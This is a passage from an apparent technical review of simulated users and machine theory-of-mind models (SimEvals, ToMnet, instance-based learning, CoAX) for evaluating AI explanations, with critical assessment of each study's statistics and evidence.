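*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with an existing study of professional fraud analysts. The analysts had reviewed online purchases, each described by 112 features, using an AI's fraud score and an explanation showing the six most important features. The explanations came from LIME or one of two methods designed for tree-based models. For each method, a learner trained on 1,000 transactions and predicted which of another 500 were fraudulent.

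Martin and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue that the learners and the analysts lost through mistakes. The analysts lost 9.2% with the AI's score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with an explanation. The learners lost 9.7% without an explanation and between 7.1% and 10.3% with one. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to either group. Martin and colleagues conclude that running SimEvals first could have helped the original researchers choose better candidate explanations.

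However, agreement that nothing helped is weak evidence, because a method that never detected differences would produce the same result. Wang and Hu note the same problem for language models. The fraud study's margins of error were also wide enough that it could have missed useful differences.

Martin and colleagues then tested whether the learners could predict the analysts' individual decisions. They measured the chance that a transaction an analyst called fraudulent would get a higher score than one the analyst did not, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The result was between 0.68 and 0.73 for the learners, and between 0.70 and 0.73 for the AI's own fraud score, which uses no simulated user. SimEvals is meant to compare explanations, and this result gives no reason to use it to predict what a particular person will do.

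### Building a user's limits into the simulation

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, also trained the learner on correct answers but gave it some human limits. Their simulated user was a decision tree that could apply at most two tests in a row. It learned from ten examples and rounded every number to one significant figure. A more restricted version, meant to represent someone short of time or attention, used only the two largest attribution scores when adding up the evidence for an answer.

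Nofshin and colleagues compared properties of attributions rather than named methods such as LIME and SHAP. A faithful attribution closely reproduces the AI's behaviour around the case, a sparse one has few non-zero scores, and a robust one changes little between similar cases. They built explanations with different mixtures of these properties and simulated 18 combinations of task, AI and user.

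In the simulations, the most useful property of an explanation depended on the task. Faithful explanations were best for detecting whether an AI had used a forbidden feature, since even a small influence mattered. Robust explanations were best for predicting the effect of a change when the AI's output followed a steady trend with small waves on top, because they described the trend without the waves. For forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well, except when the simulated user had limited attention, where sparse ones did better.

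Nofshin and colleagues then tested four of the combinations on people. Participants answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens, so that medical knowledge would not help. Some worked under time pressure, to represent limited attention. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of ten people for each explanation in each test.

The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held for the participants as a whole, and none was significantly reversed. All three predictions about forbidden features held, but none of the five about time pressure did. Among the top-scoring half of participants in each condition, 13 of the 17 held, including the prediction that sparse explanations would beat faithful ones under time pressure.

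Nofshin and colleagues selected the top half by the same scores that they then compared, which widens the gap between useful and useless explanations. With a useful explanation, the top half are mostly people who worked out how to use it, while with a useless one they are mostly lucky guessers. A designer cannot identify the successful half before a study. Nofshin and colleagues also made the test more favourable by choosing combinations with clear simulated effects and preferring questions on which the simulated user had shown those effects. Seven out of 17 is the fairer guide to an ordinary group of users, although with so few people the study could easily have missed real differences.

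Participants' written strategies show behavior that the decision tree left out. In the forbidden-feature task, four people checked whether the feature's score was the smallest on the screen, when they needed to check whether it was zero. Across the tasks, sixteen people tried to work out the AI's rules from the ten practice cases, and fifteen said they had no strategy. Some people outdid the simulation by checking for exactly zero, which caught small influences that the tree missed because it had learned too high a threshold.

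One of the simulation's predictions seems to have been right for the wrong reason. People did predict the effects of changes best with robust explanations, but many did so by ignoring the explanations and learning the trend from the practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to ignore explanations that never changed.

It is also unclear how much the tree's human-like limits contributed. Nofshin and colleagues got similar simulation results when they replaced the tree with a neural network or a nearest-neighbour method. Limiting attention to two scores did change the predictions, but those predictions were the least accurate when tested with people. They propose adjusting the simulated user to fit data from a small pilot study, which would bring the method closer to imitation learning.

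### Screening with language models

In 2026, Bin Rawshan and colleagues used ordinary learners as baselines for their cognitive models. Several researchers have turned to language models for screening. A language model can read instructions and explanations in the form people see, and needs no separate training for each task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models in place of the participants in a study that compared counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model and on settings such as its memory of earlier answers.

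*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rank explanations that describe an AI's reasoning through broad concepts instead of individual inputs. The models saw explanations only while learning and had to predict the AI's outputs for new cases without them, which prevents the leak in the census example. Running GPT-4o-mini on 24,560 experimental settings cost about $7. Different language models gave consistent rankings, but they may share habits that people lack, so their rankings still need to be compared with human results. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* does this on a larger scale, comparing the rankings of 14 models that handle both text and images with five human studies.

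## ToMnet: a neural network that learns to predict unfamiliar agents

ToMnet adapts its predictions to each individual after a few observations, whereas Li and Yin's network and the SimEvals learner make the same prediction for everyone who views a given screen. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet only on artificial agents.

### Three networks trained together

The agents move around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects in random places. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. An episode is one run through a grid, and normally ends when the agent reaches and consumes an object. ToMnet receives some of an agent's past episodes and the current episode so far, and has to predict what the agent will do next.

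The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds these lists together. The mental state net summarises the current episode in a similar way, taking the character embedding into account. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current state of the grid:

e_char = C(episode 1) + C(episode 2) + …

e_mental = M(current episode so far, e_char)

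prediction = P(current grid, e_char, e_mental)

The prediction has three parts: a probability for each of the five actions, a probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of where the agent will spend its time. Training adjusts all three networks together, over many agents, so that the predictions assign higher probability to what the agents actually did. The embeddings come to hold whatever information helps the prediction net, without anyone specifying it in advance.

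Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the trained weights to a Bayesian prior (expectations before any evidence) and each agent's embedding to a posterior (expectations updated by the evidence).

They also distinguish this from imitation learning, in which the model has to produce the behaviour itself. An observer only has to predict it, at whatever level is useful, such as the agent's goal instead of its next step. The observer may also have more information than the agent. ToMnet receives the whole grid, while some of its agents can see only the squares around them, so it has to allow for what they can't see to predict them well. Similarly, a user model that stores all ten practice wines has to allow for a volunteer who has forgotten half of them.

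### What a learned prior is worth

The simplest experiment used agents that ignored the grid and chose each action with a fixed probability. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's five probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that sum to one. Its concentration parameter α controls how uneven they are. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one action it almost always takes, while with α = 3, most agents mix all five. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet for each value of α on 1,000 agents, with zero to ten observed actions per agent.

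Bayes's rule gives the ideal prediction for these agents. If an agent has gone left n times in N observed moves, the chance that it goes left next is

(n + α) / (N + 5α)

Before any observation, the ideal predicted probability of "left" is one fifth for both kinds of agent. After a single "left", it rises to 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 for the nearly deterministic agents, but only to 4/16 = 0.25 for the erratic ones. After five lefts in five moves, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. ToMnet's predictions closely matched the ideal ones, although its training included neither the formula nor the value of α.

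One observation is therefore almost enough to predict an agent's behavior in the first population but barely helps in the second, and an observer can learn which applies only from other members of the population. Using the wrong prior can produce worse predictions than using none. For example, if an observer trained on nearly deterministic agents sees an erratic agent go left once, it gives "left" a probability of 0.96 and each other action about 0.01, but erratic agents repeat the move only a quarter of the time on average. The observer's average NLL is 3.50, compared with 1.60 for the right prior and 1.61 for an even guess among five actions. The opposite mistake increases NLL less, since an observer that expects erratic agents scores 1.40 on nearly deterministic ones, compared with 0.21 for the right prior.

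When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one ToMnet on both populations, it also learned to infer which kind of agent it was observing. If the two kinds are equally common, a first "left" does not distinguish them. After a second "left", the nearly deterministic kind is about four times as likely as the erratic kind, but if the second action is "up", the erratic kind is about twenty times as likely. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because earlier work had shown that networks trained in this way approximate Bayesian inference.

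### Goals and three kinds of agent

Each of the next agents strongly preferred one of four objects, received a small penalty for every step, and planned the best route. When ToMnet was given one complete past episode, its predictions of the agent's next move, target and path in a new grid broadly matched what the agent did. With no past episodes, it still predicted better than chance, because all the agents shared some habits, such as moving away from corners.

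In one variant, a fifth of the agents received a much larger penalty for each step and so usually took the nearest object. If an agent had made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, which was green, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take something nearby again. Similarly, a volunteer who always follows the longest bar in an explanation may trust it or may be saving effort, and trials where the longest bar is also the easiest thing to use cannot distinguish between the two.

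Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error. One kind was blind, a second saw a window of 5 by 5 squares but had no memory, and a third had both the window and a memory. Each agent's best strategy was to visit a subgoal and then consume its preferred object. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and predicted what another 120 would do. Each set of 120 came from only 30 trained networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues made four agents from each network by swapping the objects in its inputs, so the agents varied less than 120 separately trained networks would have.

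The table shows the average loss on the 120 unfamiliar agents, with lower being better. For actions, the loss is the NLL.

| Parts of ToMnet included | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

An NLL of 0.73 means that the full network typically gave the agent's actual action a probability of 0.48, up from 0.33 for the prediction net alone. The full network did almost as well on unfamiliar agents as on the training agents, where its NLL was 0.72. When Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped character embeddings between agents, the NLL rose to 1.69, slightly worse than giving every action equal probability.

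When the researchers limited how much information an embedding could carry, the agents without memory fell into two clusters that the researchers had not known about. One cluster explored the grid by following the walls clockwise, and the other by following them anticlockwise. An observer trained on people might similarly find types of user that nobody had thought to look for.

### Predicting an agent that is mistaken

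Psychologists often test theory of mind with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look in the original place.

In the gridworld version, an agent saw its preferred object but had to visit the subgoal before returning for it. When the agent reached the subgoal, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent with a 5 by 5 window noticed the swap only if the object's old location was within two squares, and otherwise headed back there. ToMnet's input showed every swap, including those the agent missed, but it still predicted that the agent would return to the old location after an unseen swap and change course after a visible one.

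ToMnet learned a soft boundary. It predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agents' immediate behaviour, although swaps outside the window had none. A user model would make the equivalent mistake if it predicted that volunteers would react slightly to information they have not noticed.

ToMnet produced the same pattern even when its training episodes contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to the agents' behaviour rather than to any special feature of the network. Competent agents with limited sight act on what they have seen, and a network trained to predict them learns this.

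It is less clear that ToMnet represents beliefs. It could pass the test by learning that nearby objects affect an agent's next step and distant ones mostly do not, a pattern that would hold equally in training without swaps. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly attributes the performance of ToMnet-N, an extended version tested in more varied environments, mainly to pattern recognition.

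Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version that predicts beliefs explicitly. They trained the agents to report, at every step, the probability that each object was in each possible place. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower fields of view would hold more false beliefs. But this version needs the reports as training data, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt it would scale to the real world, where an observer has much less access to what others believe and cannot predict their beliefs about everything.

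### What users of explanations would require

Artificial agents can generate any amount of behaviour. In every experiment after the one with random agents, ToMnet trained on 32 million examples (two million batches of 16), while Li and Yin's whole dataset has 4,080 decisions. A smaller network would need far fewer examples, but it would still need many people, because each person is only one example of how people differ.

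It would also need several records from each person, some as input to the character net and others as behaviour to predict. Splitting one session into parts is a poor substitute if people are still learning the task, because the early parts describe a less experienced user. Rabinowitz and colleagues assumed that agents carry nothing over from one episode to the next. Because the character net adds its episode summaries together, their order makes no difference. A volunteer who trusted the bars in the first session and stopped trusting them in the second would get the same embedding as one who did the reverse. A model of users who learn would have to process past sessions in order.

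The people in the training data must also resemble the people the designer wants to simulate. Online volunteers reading about wine may be more erratic than fraud analysts reading about purchases. The random-agent experiment shows that an observer can badly misjudge an agent from a single choice if it was trained on agents that were more consistent or less consistent.

To predict beliefs as well as clicks, researchers would have to ask volunteers what they think the AI is doing, much as Biswas and colleagues asked how reliable it was. A network trained on their answers would reproduce any rounding or inattention in them. Frequent questions may also make people think about the AI more carefully than they otherwise would.

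### Observers trained on people

Some direct descendants of ToMnet still use artificial agents. *ToMCAT* (2025), a system for cooperation in teams, reuses ToMnet's three networks but trains them on 2,000 generated examples for each type of agent. The closest equivalents that model people come from chess, where online platforms hold long records of individual players' games.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, built Maia4All from a network that predicts moves from the position and the player's rating. They first trained that network further on "prototype" players with long histories, giving each player an embedding. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and blends their embeddings. Further training then adjusts the blend to the player's own moves, whereas ToMnet needs no further training for a new agent.

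With about 20 games from each new player, Maia4All correctly predicted 53.2% of later moves, compared with 51.5% for the original network. With about 500 games, its accuracy rose to 53.7%. An earlier method needed 5,000 games per player to improve at all. Without the prototype stage, accuracy was 51.9%, so most of the gain depended on first learning how individuals differ. Accuracy also fell when Tang and colleagues chose prototypes only from weak, average or strong players, which confirms with real people that the prior has to fit the population.

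The gain of 1.7 percentage points is small, but the highest achievable accuracy is well below 100% because people do not always make the same move in the same position. Given about 20 games, the matching network identified the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. People can therefore have a highly recognisable style even if knowing it only slightly improves predictions of their next choice.

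A better general model may improve predictions more than adding detail about individuals. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) cites 57.1% accuracy for a newer chess model that is not tuned to individuals, but the test sets differ, so this result can't be compared directly with Maia4All's. Models of game players also benefit from much more data than studies of explanations have. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes learning a style vector for each of 47,864 chess players and 2,000 players of the video game Rocket League.

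A designer with a new explanation format needs to predict a person's behaviour in a different task from the one already observed. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a person's choices in one task and predict the same person's choices in another. They collected 261,551 decisions by 591 people across 12 tasks, which covered learning which option pays best, weighing risks and delays, sorting things into categories, and sharing money. Each person was assigned six tasks, and the median session took 36 minutes.

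For people outside the training data, the model predicted choices in new tasks better than Centaur, a language model trained on many psychology experiments without linking each person's choices across tasks. Its NLL per choice was 0.04 to 0.08 lower. Compared with the best untuned language model, its NLL was about 0.08 to 0.10 lower when the new task involved learning from rewards, but only 0.01 to 0.03 lower in other tasks. Tests showed that these gains depended on giving the model the right person's record. The base payment was £5 per person, or about £3,000 in total, which is similar to the cost of the wine study. A comparable dataset in which each volunteer reads several kinds of explanation therefore looks affordable.

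*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model that uses data from far more people but mostly predicts questionnaire answers. Chiron was trained on 192,179 records containing about 1.07 million decisions. Across 29 domains, it correctly predicted 50.4% of withheld responses, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for general-purpose language models.

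Chiron was also trained on people's own reports to estimate their traits and feelings, much as the explicit-belief version of ToMnet was trained on its agents' reports. Its estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general models. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people, so a designer would need to check an observer's estimates of a user's beliefs or feelings carefully before relying on them.

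### Whether the structure has to be built in

Ho and Griffiths accept that ToMnet reproduced several findings about theory of mind with fairly standard methods, given enough data and computation, but they doubt that such methods are sufficient. They cite experiments by Nematzadeh and colleagues in which standard neural networks had trouble representing false beliefs explicitly, because the networks did not separate how things appear from how they are. Ho and Griffiths conclude that an observer probably needs some built-in assumptions about rational action, such as that people pursue their desires in light of their beliefs.

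Such assumptions could, for example, sharpen ToMnet's soft boundary. An observer that assumed agents act only on what they have seen would only have to estimate the size of each agent's window. It could then predict that an agent won't react immediately to a swap it hasn't seen, and would need far fewer examples.

Some evidence from real people also favours built-in structure. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, asked ten people to act out ten routines in a gridworld, such as patrolling clockwise. Their method, ROTE, assumes that behaviour follows a short program. A language model writes candidate programs, and ROTE uses Bayes's rule to give more weight to those that fit the moves so far. ROTE predicted people's moves significantly better than a recurrent network modelled on Rabinowitz and colleagues' work, and about as well as 25 human observers. ROTE had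 an advantage in this comparison, because the people were following scripts and the network had trained only on artificial agents. Human observers did better than ROTE on some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

The main reply to Ho and Griffiths is that a network can learn the structure from suitable examples. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) first trained a network on synthetic data from a Bayesian model of how people learn concepts, then tuned it on human answers. In one task, people saw a few numbers produced by a hidden rule and judged which other numbers the rule would produce. In another, they learned logical rules for sorting objects. The table gives the total NLL on held-out human answers.

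| Model | Number rules | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model alone | 31,333 | 79,023 |
| Network trained on human answers only | 31,465 | 106,926 |
| Network trained on synthetic data, then human answers | 28,158 | 69,424 |

The network with both kinds of training did best, and it learned some of the ways people depart from the theory. Given 66 and 78, for example, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", a rule that most people miss or find unconvincing. Without the synthetic data, the network did worse than the Bayesian model. Researchers did not have to build the structure into the network, but they still had to write it down to generate the synthetic data.

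Language models may be able to supply some of it instead. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a network whose expectations about the world come from language models. In one category-learning experiment, this network was the best model for an estimated 32% of participants, compared with 24% for the strongest hand-built model, though the margins of error overlap.

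To apply Lake and colleagues' method to users of explanations, researchers would simulate thousands of volunteers with a cognitive model, train an observer on them, and tune the observer on choices from a small pilot study. The pilot could correct some of the cognitive model's mistakes, but it would supply only a few hundred real decisions, so the cognitive model would already have to be roughly right about how people read the bars.

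## A memory-based observer tested against people in the same gridworld

Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test whether people make the same predictions as ToMnet about the same agents. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, used a similar task but replaced ToMnet's networks with a model of human memory, and recruited people to do the task too. The people watched an artificial agent move around a grid and then predicted what it would do in a new grid. This is forward simulation without an explanation, so a program that predicts people's answers is a user model. ToMnet is trained to predict the agents accurately, whereas Nguyen and Gonzalez wanted an observer that succeeds and fails as people do.

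### How the model recalls and decides

Their model uses instance-based learning theory, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) set out in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*. An instance is a memory of one decision's situation, action and outcome. In the gridworld, the situation is the square the agent is on, the action is a move in one of four directions, and the outcome is a number measuring how well the move turned out.

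Each instance i has an activation. The formula comes from ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition:

Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) + noise

Here t is the present time, the sum runs over the times t′ at which the memory was used, and d is the rate of decay. With the usual value of d, 0.5, each use adds one divided by the square root of its age to the sum. Without noise, a memory used 1, 4 and 9 steps ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.33) = 0.61, compared with ln 1 = 0 for a memory used only once, 1 step ago.

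The formula weighs how often a memory was used against how recently it was used. A memory used 16, 25 and 36 steps ago has an activation of −0.48, which is lower than that of the memory used once, 1 step ago. If ten more steps pass without either being used, the activation of the memory used three times falls to −0.67 and that of the memory used once falls to −1.20, so the older memory is then stronger.

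The noise is a fresh random number each time, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 at the usual setting (σ = 0.25), so a weaker memory sometimes wins. Activation then determines the probability of retrieval:

pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is σ√2, or about 0.35. If only the memories with activations of 0.61 and 0 compete, their probabilities are 85% and 15%.

The last step, blending, averages the remembered outcomes x, weighted by these probabilities:

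V = Σ pᵢ xᵢ

If both memories are of moving left from the same square, with outcomes of 0.9 and 0.1, the blended value of moving left is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. The model calculates a blended value for each possible move and chooses the move with the highest value.

The full theory also lowers the activation of memories that only partly resemble the present situation. The penalty grows with each mismatched attribute, according to *Internals*, DDM Lab's documentation for software that runs these models. Nguyen and Gonzalez left out this partial matching, so their model recalls only experiences of exactly the same square. Bin Rawshan and colleagues restored it for CoAX because readers of explanations rarely see the same case twice. In *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, Gonzalez (2023) identifies the two least developed parts of the theory as how people recognize similar situations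 and how they credit a delayed outcome to the actions that led to it.

There is some evidence that the theory carries over between tasks. Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez found in *Instance-based Learning* that one model accurately described people's choices in three tasks: choosing repeatedly between two options, learning probabilities, and choosing while the environment changed.

### Predicting agents in new grids

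The agents in the first experiment had learned by trial and error to seek the most valuable of four coloured objects, under much the same rules as ToMnet's agents. The observer saw an agent's moves but not its rewards. It used how often the agent had consumed each object to estimate the agent's preferences, and from these it predicted the agent's first move and final object in a new grid.

Nguyen and Gonzalez varied how tempting the wrong objects were. In a simple grid, the best object was at most one step farther away than the nearest alternative. In a complex grid, it was at least four steps farther away. In a random grid, the distances were random. They simulated 100 agents in each setting, using the default decay and noise values instead of fitting them to data. The table gives the observer's accuracy with 95% margins of error.

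| Grid | Next action | Object consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Random | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Complex | 0.34 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |

Guessing would score 0.25 on either question, so the observer barely beat chance in complex grids. This was partly because the agents often settled for a nearby object there, and an observer that has correctly identified an agent's favourite is wrong whenever the agent takes something else.

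Accuracy also depends on how the agents were trained. In the first version, *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* (2020), an observer with the same decay and noise predicted the object correctly for 69% of agents in randomly generated grids, compared with 53% in the 2021 version. The 2020 agents didn't discount distant rewards, while the 2021 agents discounted them slightly.

Nguyen and Gonzalez recruited people on Mechanical Turk and kept 198 who passed the attention checks. Participants watched 20 episodes in random grids. In each, they saw the first half of the agent's path, predicted its next step and its goal, and then saw the whole path. Afterwards they made the same two predictions for six new grids, two of each type, before the agent had moved.

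People were significantly less accurate in complex grids than in simple ones on both questions, as the model had predicted. Nguyen and Gonzalez found no significant difference between average human accuracy and the model's for any type of grid. They conclude that the model's predictions align very well with people's.

### How close the match is

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the model and people are equally accurate. The model's 53% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 62%, so people could differ from it by several points without the test detecting it. To support a claim of equality, Nguyen and Gonzalez would have needed to choose a tolerable gap in advance, say five points, and show that the real gap was smaller. A hundred simulated agents are too few for that, though simulating more would be easy.

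The model also trained on many more episodes than people watched, 500 compared with 20. It learned about the grid only through the agent's moves, one step at a time, while people could see the whole grid. Nguyen and Gonzalez do not report how the model performs after 20 episodes. If it needs all 500 to do as well as a person, it is a poor guide to how quickly people learn, which a designer would want to know when deciding how many practice cases to give.

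Even at equal accuracy, the model and a person could often disagree. If each predicts the correct object in 53% of grids, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong objects, they agree on only 35% of grids. The 198 participants made 1,188 predictions of each type in the test phase, enough to score the model choice by choice with NLL, but the study compares only averages. In a later article, Gonzalez criticises this practice and asks researchers to evaluate models of human decisions on individuals, and on the process behind each decision as well as the outcome.

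The experiment also does not show that a theory of memory was necessary. Nguyen and Gonzalez did not run ToMnet on their human data. A much simpler observer that counted the objects an agent had consumed and assumed it would walk straight to its favourite might have shown the same drop in complex grids. The model's estimate of the agent's goal already depends on such a count.

In another version of the simulation, the observer saw only one move from each past episode, and the modellers supplied even more of the reasoning. They divided the grid into four areas around the agent and assumed that the agent's favourite object lay in the area it entered most often. If that area was empty, the observer picked an object at random. This rule has no basis in the theory of memory, and it resembles the hand-crafting for particular settings that the paper criticises in earlier models. Accuracy was considerably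 lower than with full paths and hardly varied with the type of grid. The human participants saw full paths, so their results do not test the rule.

Nguyen and Gonzalez also gave participants short tests of related social skills, such as working out what one person believes about another's beliefs. Scores on these tests did not correlate with accuracy in the gridworld. However, individual accuracy is a noisy measure with only six test grids per person, so the study could easily have missed a modest correlation.

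### Agents that miss a change

The second experiment repeated ToMnet's version of the Sally-Anne task, in which objects may swap places when the agent visits a subgoal, and the swap may happen in or out of its sight. Nguyen and Gonzalez used 100 agents that moved at random, 100 trained by trial and error, and 100 that themselves used instance-based learning.

They measured how much a swap changed where an agent ended up, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and compared the real change with the observer's prediction. When the swap was out of sight, the observer correctly predicted that both types of learning agent would mostly go back to the old location. When it was in sight, the predictions differed significantly from the behaviour of the trial-and-error agents (p = 0.02) but not from that of the instance-based agents (p = 0.11). Those two results are too similar to establish that the observer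 predicted agents of its own type better. The 2020 version also suggests an advantage for its own type, with a typical error of 0.048 for instance-based agents, 0.071 for trial-and-error agents and 0.242 for random ones.

The observer made a mistake about random agents. These agents wandered, so they seldom returned to the old location, and the observer predicted their behaviour as if they had seen the swap. A user model could make the same mistake with a volunteer who clicks at random, by treating the clicks as evidence of what the volunteer knows.

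This was an easier test than the one ToMnet passed. The observer was given the distance of each swap and learned from up to 500 episodes how often agents returned at each distance, whereas ToMnet predicted correctly even when trained without swaps. No human observers predicted the agents' behavior in this experiment, so it cannot show that the model handles false beliefs as people do.

### Memory in a learned observer

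Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), a separate group, object in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* that the 2021 model gives the observer access to the agent's reward for each experience. The objection is mistaken as worded, since Nguyen and Gonzalez state repeatedly that the rewards were hidden. But every instance needs an outcome, and the observer could fill it in only because it saw which object the agent consumed and treated consumption as a sign of preference. Where behaviour has no such visible end point, the modellers would have to supply the outcomes another way. This is less of a problem in studies of explanations, where researchers usually tell volunteers what counts as a correct answer.

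The group's alternative, called ToMMY, is a neural network that learns how to use its memory. It stores every step of an agent's past episodes. To make a prediction, it picks out the ten moments in the current episode that most resemble the present one, and uses them to look up similar moments in the past. Each stored moment j gets a weight

wⱼ = e^(sⱼ/β) / Σ e^(sₖ/β)

where s measures similarity and β is a temperature. ToMMY then averages what it has stored, using these weights. The calculation has the same form as retrieval and blending in instance-based learning. The difference lies in the exponent, where ACT-R has a fixed formula for recency and frequency and ToMMY has a similarity that depends on learned representations.

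The researchers tested ToMMY in a building where the observer could see only the room the agent was in. The agent picked up a ball of its favourite colour in the first room and then walked past other balls. ToMMY identified the agent's preference more accurately than ToMnet, which compresses the whole past into one summary. In a harder version, the agent saw some keys, learned in another room which one it needed, and went back for it, unaware that the keys had moved. To predict the agent's path, the observer had to remember both where the keys had been and which one the agent needed, and ToMMY again did better.

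A learned observer can therefore have a memory that it consults case by case. But the study used scripted agents and no human data, so the training would not make ToMMY forget what a person forgets. A program that perfectly recalls all ten practice wines could learn to predict a forgetful volunteer, but only from records of forgetful volunteers. ACT-R's decay formula provides a pattern of forgetting without such records.

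### People working with automated aids

Later instance-based models apply the theory to people who work with AI. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, modelled 16 people searching aerial images for a target. On each trial, people could ask for a pointer from an automated aid, which answered instantly but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The screen showed how old the aid's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. Each instance in the model contained these cues, the choice made, whether the aid proved reliable, and how long the search took.

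The table compares people's average ratings of the aid's reliability with the model's estimates.

| Information on screen | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% |

The model's averages are close to the human ones, but this is a weak test of the model. Its ratings differ from the human ratings by 2.75 points on average, and answering 78% every time would differ by only 3.25. Lebiere and colleagues had also developed the model with these people's data, although they left its parameters at their default values.

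The model is more useful for explaining why people rated the aid above its true 70%. It tended to choose the aid when the cues looked good, and on those trials the aid was right 77% to 82% of the time, so the model's memories of using the aid overstated its overall accuracy. If people overrate the aid for the same reason, a designer could correct their ratings by showing them how the aid performs on the trials where they avoid it.

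Lebiere and colleagues also used the model to predict responses to a changed display. When only the age of the data remained, the model chose the aid on about 85% of trials if it had practiced with both cues, compared with 72% without that practice. They offer such results as hypotheses for future experiments with people.

In *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024) used a model to predict individual decisions by players in a simulated rescue mission. Players chose between treating every victim as they found them and treating critical victims first. After each prediction, the researchers used a technique called model tracing, which replaced the model's own choice and outcome in memory with the player's so that errors could not compound.

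The model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 100% after 20 to 25 decisions. The starting figure was inflated because either prediction counted as correct in some rooms and the model began with a built-in preference for critical victims. Without these two advantages, it started at chance but reached the same final accuracy. Always predicting the player's most frequent past choice was nearly as accurate as the model but improved less with experience, so much of the model's success came from players having stable habits.

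The same study also used activation to measure memory load. Each item a player must remember adds e^((θ − A)/s) to the load, where A is the item's activation, θ is the activation needed for recall, and s reflects noise. An item at the threshold adds 1, and an item below it adds more. Load correlated strongly with how often players forgot victims they had found. The correlation largely disappeared in missions where AI assistants used the measure to decide when to step in. A designer might use the same calculation to estimate when readers of explanations will forget their practice cases.

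*Learning to Trust* (2026) models people as keeping a running estimate of how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy, rather than storing individual experiences. They adjust this estimate after each trial, at rates that can differ for right and wrong answers. By the end of 50 trials, people's inferred expectations closely tracked the AI's real accuracy in three of four conditions, including those where the AI was overconfident or underconfident. If an AI fails on one distinctive type of case, a model with only a running estimate predicts lower trust in every later answer given with the same confidence, while an instance-based model that includes similarity predicts lower trust mainly in cases that resemble the failure.

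## CoAX: simulating users who read feature attributions

CoAX uses instance-based learning to model people who read AI explanations. Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer followed the same procedure for everyone, but people who see five wine measurements and five attribution bars can combine them in several ways. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore first listened to people do the task, then wrote a separate model for each way of reasoning they heard.

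### What people said while they worked

Twenty undergraduates thought aloud as they worked through two sessions of ten cases. In each case, they predicted the AI's label from the attribute values alone, predicted it again with the bars if the session included them, and then saw the AI's answer. The researchers grouped similar remarks in the transcripts to produce a short list of reasoning strategies.

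Without bars, students focused on a few attributes that seemed generally important and ignored the rest. One suspected that vinegar taint was related to the label, and another decided that pH was unimportant. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call this strategy sensitive-features categorization.

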